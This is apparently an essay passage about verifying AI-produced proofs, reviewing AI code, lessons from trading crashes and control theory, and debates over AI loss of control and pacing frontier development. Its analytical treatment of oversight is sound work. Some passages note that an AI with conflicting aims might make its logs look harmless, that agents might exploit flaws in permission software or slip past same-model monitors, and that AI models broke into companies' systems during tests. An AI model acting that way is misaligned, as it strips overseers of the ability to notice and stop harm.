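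Some mathematicians now insist on such code. In July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page counterexample that an AI had found. According to the link blog skybrian, Buzzard said he wouldn't read it and asked for a Lean version. He received a 1,076-line version four hours later.

Automated proof checkers can save people a great deal of reading. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of roughly 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and a person reading 223 lines per afternoon would need about 300 years to finish it. The organization that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after the announcement.

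That reading rate comes from *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), which studies the work the checker leaves to people. The checker's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but it can't check whether that statement matches what mathematicians mean. Suppose a model has to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the code mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. Every even number is 1 plus an odd number, so the proof takes a few lines and the kernel accepts it.

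Kallel and El Louadi found that ten proofs OpenAI published in August contain 379 times as much code as the statements they prove. They call one 223-line statement "an afternoon's work for the right reader." But the statements use 218 custom definitions where they could have used ones from Lean's shared library. A reader has to compare each custom definition with the term's usual meaning, which can take a specialist days.

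One of those proofs, a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes, was still in dispute four weeks later. In May, by contrast, OpenAI announced a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős, and five mathematicians published a readable, checked version the same day. They must have seen it beforehand, so their work took more than a day. But OpenAI's August files listed only AI agents as reviewers.

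If each of the 722 manuscripts had a checked proof and an expert needed four hours for each statement, the work would take about a year and a half instead of 14 years. At three days per statement, it would take almost nine years. Better shared libraries could help, because mathematicians need to vet each definition only once. People may also want to know that the paper and the code contain the same proof. In the Navier–Stokes case they don't, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, although the code probably contains a valid solution.

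### The objection from 1979

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that people come to believe a theorem because many mathematicians have read, criticized, taught and used it. They thought a computer's approval couldn't replace this process. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to OpenAI's manuscripts, which they call industrial pollution because writing a proof now takes almost no effort while human attention remains scarce.

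They first ask who checks the definitions. In Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. The formula fails for a picture frame, which gives 0, because Euler had no definition that excluded holes. Mathematicians needed another hundred years to find the right definition. Kallel and El Louadi agree with them on this point.

DeMillo and Lipton then ask who checks the checker. In the summer of 2026, people used AI to find errors in Lean, and a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem, passed the kernel. An independent checker missed the error too. Lean's developers rely on several kernels written by different programmers, and Lean (2026) lists versions in three programming languages. The Collatz case shows that these can share a mistake, much as copies of a model do. But once programmers have fixed an error, they can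 recheck every old proof. Human referees are no safer. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recalls that referees worked for years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and couldn't certify all of it.

Their last objection is that an unreadable proof is useless even if it is correct, because people learn only whether the result is verified and can't take a new technique from it. This matters for the pace of research, since people can build only on ideas they understand. Still, such a proof can be useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a cipher is safe and may not care how the proof works.

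A readable version can also follow quickly. After OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain problems take to solve, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In another case, five physicists deliberately delayed the explanation by keeping OpenAI's 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, to themselves while they studied it. After they released the Lean code, others had AI agents write explanations within hours, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. The post also criticizes the proof for establishing much less than OpenAI's announcement suggested, a discrepancy the kernel can't detect.

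Many Lean users don't see machine checking as a rival to the social process. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no mathematician can personally check every result they use. With Lean, strangers can each prove part of a theorem without having to trust one another. Not all Lean users think the code settles everything. In a Lean community forum discussion about advice for amateurs, Rute (2025) warned that it "isn't as simple as 'write the proof in Lean.'" Both sides accept that people have to check what a statement means, but they disagree about whether a checked proof that nobody has understood counts as mathematics.

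### Reviewing code

Most software is not proved correct. Programmers write tests, but these cover only some situations, and someone has to judge whether a change does what the project needs. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks in their own open-source projects, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. They used fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up its code.

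Wang and Shao's team found something similar among their freelancers. Those who used AI for single steps were 24.3% faster than people who worked without it, while those who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and correct its work. Judging by the study's percentages, the 17.7% figure is based on only about three pieces of work, and the people who delegated everything tended to be less skilled at the task.

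A larger dataset shows code changes piling up for review. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking programmers' work, analyzed data from more than 10,000 programmers for *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). In teams that used AI heavily, programmers completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more code changes, but reviews took 91% longer. The changes were also much larger on average, and these teams may have differed from the others in ways besides their use of AI.

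AI tools have improved a great deal since these studies. METR later investigated how much they speed up research at Anthropic. It estimated that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. If AI did its share of the work instantly, a doubling would mean that half of the original work still went at the old pace. This is a rough reading, because the amount of hardware also changed and AI was already helping in the earlier period. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report.

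## Keeping control of systems that act faster than people, 2010 to 2026

When programmers review a change before anyone uses it, a mistake does no harm while they read. Trading firms can't work that way, because their programs buy and sell within thousandths of a second. Financial markets are therefore a good test of the condition behind Wiener's argument, L < H, which requires people's oversight lag (L) to be shorter than the time they have to prevent irreversible harm (H).

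### The flash crash, minute by minute

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indices that had already lost more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the crash to an investment firm that wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The firm used a program that sold them at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

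Trading volume was a bad guide to lasting demand. By 2:45 p.m., long-term sellers had sold about 80,000 contracts and long-term buyers had bought only about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. High-speed trading firms passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. The program sold 4,500 contracts after a minute in which 50,000 changed hands and 9,000 after a minute in which 100,000 did, so it could sell faster as the market got worse.

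The table adds details from ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) and from CME Group, which runs the futures exchange.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 | Futures begin to fall more than 5% in four and a half minutes |
| 2:44 | The New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities start arriving 5 to 20 seconds late, or later |
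| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed firms trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price drops another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and futures soon start to recover |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

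Traders had time to see the price falling and press a button during those four and a half minutes, but they didn't know what the fall meant. It could have been a response to news, since Greece was in a debt crisis that week, or the result of someone's mistake or faulty data. The late quotes made faulty data more plausible. The regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, and it was incomplete. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

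The exchange's software could trigger the five-second pause without an explanation for the price fall, because it only checked whether the next trades would move the price too far. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM), the pause came exactly when the futures reached their low for the day.

Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from their earlier level. People who had sold at half price got nothing back, because their trades were within that limit. The cancellations made some of the harm reversible, so H was longer than the crash.

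### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the system that sent out orders for Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, sent more than 4 million orders in the first 45 minutes of trading while processing 212 orders from customers, according to the SEC. Knight's staff had installed new code incorrectly, which set off an old function that no longer detected when an order had been filled. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each of those minutes.

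The staff had a chance to notice the error before the market opened, since the first automated email about it went out about an hour and a half earlier. The system had sent them 97 of these emails by the opening, but they generally didn't read such messages because nobody had designed them as alerts, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

Once trading began, the staff noticed the problem but misunderstood it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function there too. Knight's program for monitoring financial risk wasn't connected to the system that sent orders, so it couldn't stop them when the firm passed its own limits, as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains. If the two had been connected, Knight could have stopped the orders at a much smaller loss without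 anyone understanding the cause. Exchanges let most of the trades stand.

### Crashes shorter than a reaction time

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), the physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for crashes that ended before anyone could respond. They counted an event if a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, about 14 per trading day.

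The pattern changed for crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and upward spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds, which were much more frequent. The researchers concluded that only machines take part in the market below these durations. They noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realize that the king is in danger. They wrote that financial markets have "no real-time controller", so the only way to limit the damage is to choose good rules beforehand.

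Other researchers doubt that interactions among trading programs cause most of these events. Anton Golub and colleagues attributed many of them to single large orders that used up the available offers on several exchanges at once. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared different years and also found that liquidity, the supply of offers near the current price, is the main factor. Prices recovered in similar patterns across those years, though at different rates.

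People couldn't have intervened during any of these events, whatever the cause. But thousands of them passed without bringing down the market, because each involved limited trading and most did little lasting harm. An event doesn't have to be a disaster even when L is far too long for people to stop it.

### Do trading halts work?

After the flash crash, US regulators introduced automatic halts for individual shares. Under the version they phased in from 2013, exchanges reject trades too far from the average price of the last five minutes, typically 5% for large companies. If the price stays at this limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. A separate rule stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day.

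The flash crash's best evidence for trading halts is the difference between futures and shares. CME Group argued that futures stopped falling when its exchange paused them, while the share market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. The comparison suggests that the pause helped, although CME was defending its own exchange and extreme prices tend to attract buyers even without a pause. The New York Stock Exchange did slow trading in some falling shares, including Accenture. But there was no coordinated halt, so orders went to other exchanges with few buyers, and Accenture traded at one cent as a result.

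Halts have had mixed results since then:

- On August 24, 2015, US exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold many shares. The halts made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth.
- In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the rule's fourth day, the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule. Many economists think people rushed to sell before the market closed.
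- In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, US exchanges halted the whole market four times in ten days. Each time it reopened in an orderly way, and an industry group that studied the halts found no such rush.

This evidence comes from comparisons rather than experiments, because nobody can rerun a trading day without the halt. It suggests that halts help most when they cover all linked markets and when ordinary price swings rarely come close to the limit.

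Regulators have also allowed exchanges to slow trading all the time. In 2016 the SEC approved an exchange, IEX, that delays every order by 350 microseconds. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) warned that nobody understood how such delays would affect the whole network of exchanges. The delay protects slower machines from faster ones, but it is about a thousandth of a human reaction time, too short for people to step in.

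### What control theory adds

Control theory studies how to keep a system near a desired state. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated one of its basic limits, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). If a system can go wrong in D ways and its operator has R responses, at least D/R outcomes remain possible even if the operator always makes the best choice. For example, if a machine can go wrong in 1,024 ways and its operator has 32 responses, at least 32 outcomes remain possible. The operator would need 1,024 responses to guarantee a single good outcome.

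The law rests on the assumption that the same response to two different faults leads to two different outcomes. A stop button is an exception, because it leads to the same outcome, a stationary machine, for many different faults. An overseer who can only let a machine run or stop it may therefore be enough even for a very complicated machine, provided that stopping is safe. A market can close for five minutes without much harm, but an autopilot can't stop in mid-air.

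Ashby's law doesn't say how quickly the responses must come. The data-rate theorem does. Several control theorists developed it around 2000, and Girish Nair and Robin Evans, among others, proved general versions in 2004. It concerns systems with unstable modes, which are patterns of deviation that grow by a factor λ at each step if nobody corrects them. To keep the system under control, the feedback channel has to carry more than

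Σ log<sub>2</sub>|λ|

bits per step, added up over all the unstable modes.

If one deviation, x, doubles at each step, then λ = 2 and the limit is log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit. Suppose the controller's only information is that x lies between −1 and 1. One bit is enough to specify whether x is positive or negative. If x is positive, doubling puts it between 0 and 2, and subtracting 1 brings it back to between −1 and 1. If x is negative, the controller adds 1 instead. One bit per step therefore stops the uncertainty from growing but never reduces it, and any further disturbance would make it grow. With two bits per step, the uncertain range halves each time.

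| Bits per step | Uncertain range at the start | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2,048 |
| One bit every second step | 2 | 64 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.002 |

By this theorem, someone who handles ten bits per second could in principle control nearly ten separate deviations that each double once a second, or one that doubles almost ten times a second. In practice, the person's reaction time becomes a problem first. If the first correction takes a second to arrive, a deviation that doubles ten times a second will have grown 1,024-fold by then. A delay doesn't change the number of bits the theorem requires, but it makes the errors much larger.

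The theorem also assumes a linear system that the controller fully understands. If the controller has the direction wrong and adds 1 when it should subtract 1, a deviation of 0.5 grows to 2 instead of returning to 0, and more bits about x won't help until the controller works out its mistake. Knight's staff were in roughly this position when they removed the code that worked. Applying either result to a person supervising an AI is only an illustration, since nobody has a list of the ways an AI agent can go wrong or of its unstable modes. But the Knight case suggests that people may lose control of a system because they misunderstand it, before the amount of information they can take in becomes the limit.

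### From speed to loss of control

The argument that people will lose control of fast AI needs more than speed. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. AI systems act faster than people can notice, understand and stop what they do.
2. They can do irreversible harm within that time.
3. Their aims conflict with ours, at least in some situations.
4. They can act on the world at their own speed.
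5. People oversee them only by reacting.

The first two come from the condition L < H. People who make the argument briefly often leave out the other three.

Soares and Yudkowsky, whose book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, defend the third and fourth premises. They point out that developers train neural networks without understanding what goes on inside them, and they expect the resulting aims to differ from the intended ones. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy. People later invented sweeteners that taste good but provide almost no energy. They also expect a superhuman AI to find ways to act in the physical world, for example by paying or deceiving people until it has machines of its own.

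The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the fourth and fifth premises in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people and organizations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so what AI can do in a laboratory is a poor guide to how fast it changes the world. They also argue that people can control AI in ways other than watching it or being smarter than it, such as the fail-safes, circuit breakers, audits and strict limits on access that engineers already use with other programs. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the trading halts introduced after the flash crash as an example of regulation that works. They expect businesses to want such controls because a product that nobody can control is hard to sell.

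AI companies are a difficult case for this view because they adopt AI quickly. Within four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Hospitals and power stations may take much longer to adopt AI, but that delay doesn't offer much protection if the danger comes from AI that helps to build its successors.

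Soares thinks advance controls would fail too. Reviewing an open letter that called for better security measures and oversight, he wrote of the "utter futility" of human security measures once self-improvement gets going (quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). This claim is about intelligence more than speed. An exchange can reject a bad order from a slow program or a fast one, but a cleverer program might find a way to cause harm that the exchange has no rule against. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether people can foresee the important ways AI could do harm, which measuring thinking speed can't settle.

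The third premise matters less than it seems to. Knight lost control of its software even though the software had no aims. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, makes a similar point about much more capable systems. Even a perfectly aligned AI, one with exactly the aims its developers intended, could be beyond people's control if it were far beyond their understanding. Conflicting aims do make control harder, though. Unlike a program that is merely faulty, an AI with a reason to avoid being stopped might make its logs look harmless, so that people wouldn't notice the problem in time.

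### How people supervise agents

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, provides some evidence about the fifth premise. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. Their oversight lag then matters more, because this kind of control relies on reacting.

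Asking people to approve an AI's actions doesn't guarantee that they supervise it carefully. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 93% of its requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, but it also doesn't show how many harmful requests they would catch.

Reading speed also limits what a supervisor can follow. If an agent writes 50 tokens per second, one person can read only about a tenth of its output, or a hundredth of the output of ten such agents. Summaries help, but then the supervisor has to trust whoever or whatever wrote them.

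The lag also varies widely between people. In a 2017 driving-simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over from an automated car when asked to do so with no emergency. An engineer who allows only for the average lag would leave slower drivers without enough time.

### Limits, permissions and monitors

An invented example shows how the remedies compare. A company's agent pays bills at a rate of one $500 payment every second, and an employee checks the account once an hour. If something goes wrong right after a check, the agent can pay out $1.8 million before the next one.

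The company could ask its bank to refuse to pay out more than $20,000 a day. The agent would reach this limit in 40 seconds, but the loss would be the same if it took a thousandth of a second, because nobody has to react. However, the bank would also refuse legitimate payments on a busy day. A limit also covers only what someone thought to limit, so the agent could still do other damage, such as sending the company's customer list to a competitor.

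Narrow permissions work similarly. If the agent can pay only suppliers on a list that it can't change, it can't pay a fraudster's invoice, though it may still pay the wrong supplier. A capable agent may also find a flaw in the software that enforces the permissions.

An automated monitor can check payments as fast as the agent makes them. But if it wrongly flags 1% of good payments, then at 3,600 payments an hour the employee gets 36 false alarms and may soon stop reading them, as Knight's staff did with their emails. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agent, it may also miss the same errors.

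Even a correct alert helps only if people act on it. In 2026, AI models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had decided weeks before the breach that an alert on June 27 was no reason to stop. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic discovered incidents dating back to April. People had misjudged what they saw or hadn't looked, which led to delays of weeks or months that human reaction times can't explain.

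Finally, the company could slow the agent down. At one payment a minute, it would pay out at most $30,000 between checks. This protects against mistakes nobody has foreseen, since it gives the employee more time to notice anything odd. But the company would lose most of the benefit of a fast agent, and a competitor with a faster one may do better.

### The proposal to pace AI development

Some people want to slow the development of AI, which they call pacing. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi counted 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop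 the technical and governance tools for pacing.

The signers did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would fall behind less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Two companies may both prefer that both slow down, yet each does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does. To escape the dilemma, they need a way to check on each other and a penalty for cheating.

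In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposes a waiting period after a company trains a significantly more capable model. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, the company couldn't use that model to improve future ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. He opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits.

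The time this would gain depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose the next model needs 120 days of research at the current pace. During the wait, researchers continue at that pace with the older model, then switch to the new one.

| Waiting period | Total time if the new model doubles the pace | Total time if it makes research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 12 days |
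| 14 days | 67 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 93 days |

The 90-day wait makes little difference if AI hardly speeds up research, but it cancels most of the gain from the new model if AI speeds research up tenfold. The wait also gives people a fixed time to examine each model, though they may not finish. Once the older models are fast enough, a company could develop the next one before the wait is over.

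In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. Lifland and colleagues estimate that waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from the group's model, with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

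Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to improve future ones. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which freed staff to fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Lifland's group estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would delay automated AI research by about two weeks. It estimates that the six-week training delay would have an effect of two or three days, because other research continues, though it thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

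The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that this is nowhere near enough. He assumes that Anthropic would be unable to stop its AI after six more generations of models, so six 14-day waits would gain 84 days. He compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h who offers to slow to 85. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Whether he is right depends on how likely the disaster is and on whether the remaining companies would be less careful. Häggström and Amodei disagree at least about what a company should do on its own.

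David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He pointed out that many businesses use small custom models. His objection applies most to the plan's mandatory audits and risk assessments, which have fixed costs, and less to the waiting period, which would cover only frontier models with significantly greater capabilities.

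Altman and Brockman propose limits on capability instead of waiting times. A company would have to show that its safeguards are good enough before its models passed the next threshold. They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models. Such a limit would last until the safeguards were ready, instead of ending after a fixed 90 days. But someone has to judge the safeguards. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi raises a similar worry about Amodei's tests and audits, which he thinks companies could pass without becoming safer unless the rules are effectively enforced.

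Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, put the chance of any slowdown at zero. Since then, Anthropic has delayed a training run, and OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety work. So companies will sometimes slow down on their own, but so far only briefly. They also signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in September, and VandeHei and Allen note that no new laws had followed by early December.

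A longer slowdown would probably need other countries to take part. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so he favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that countries halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers starting with rules inside the United States, since they may be easier to get than an international agreement. Such rules could slow American companies within months but wouldn't bind a laboratory in China.
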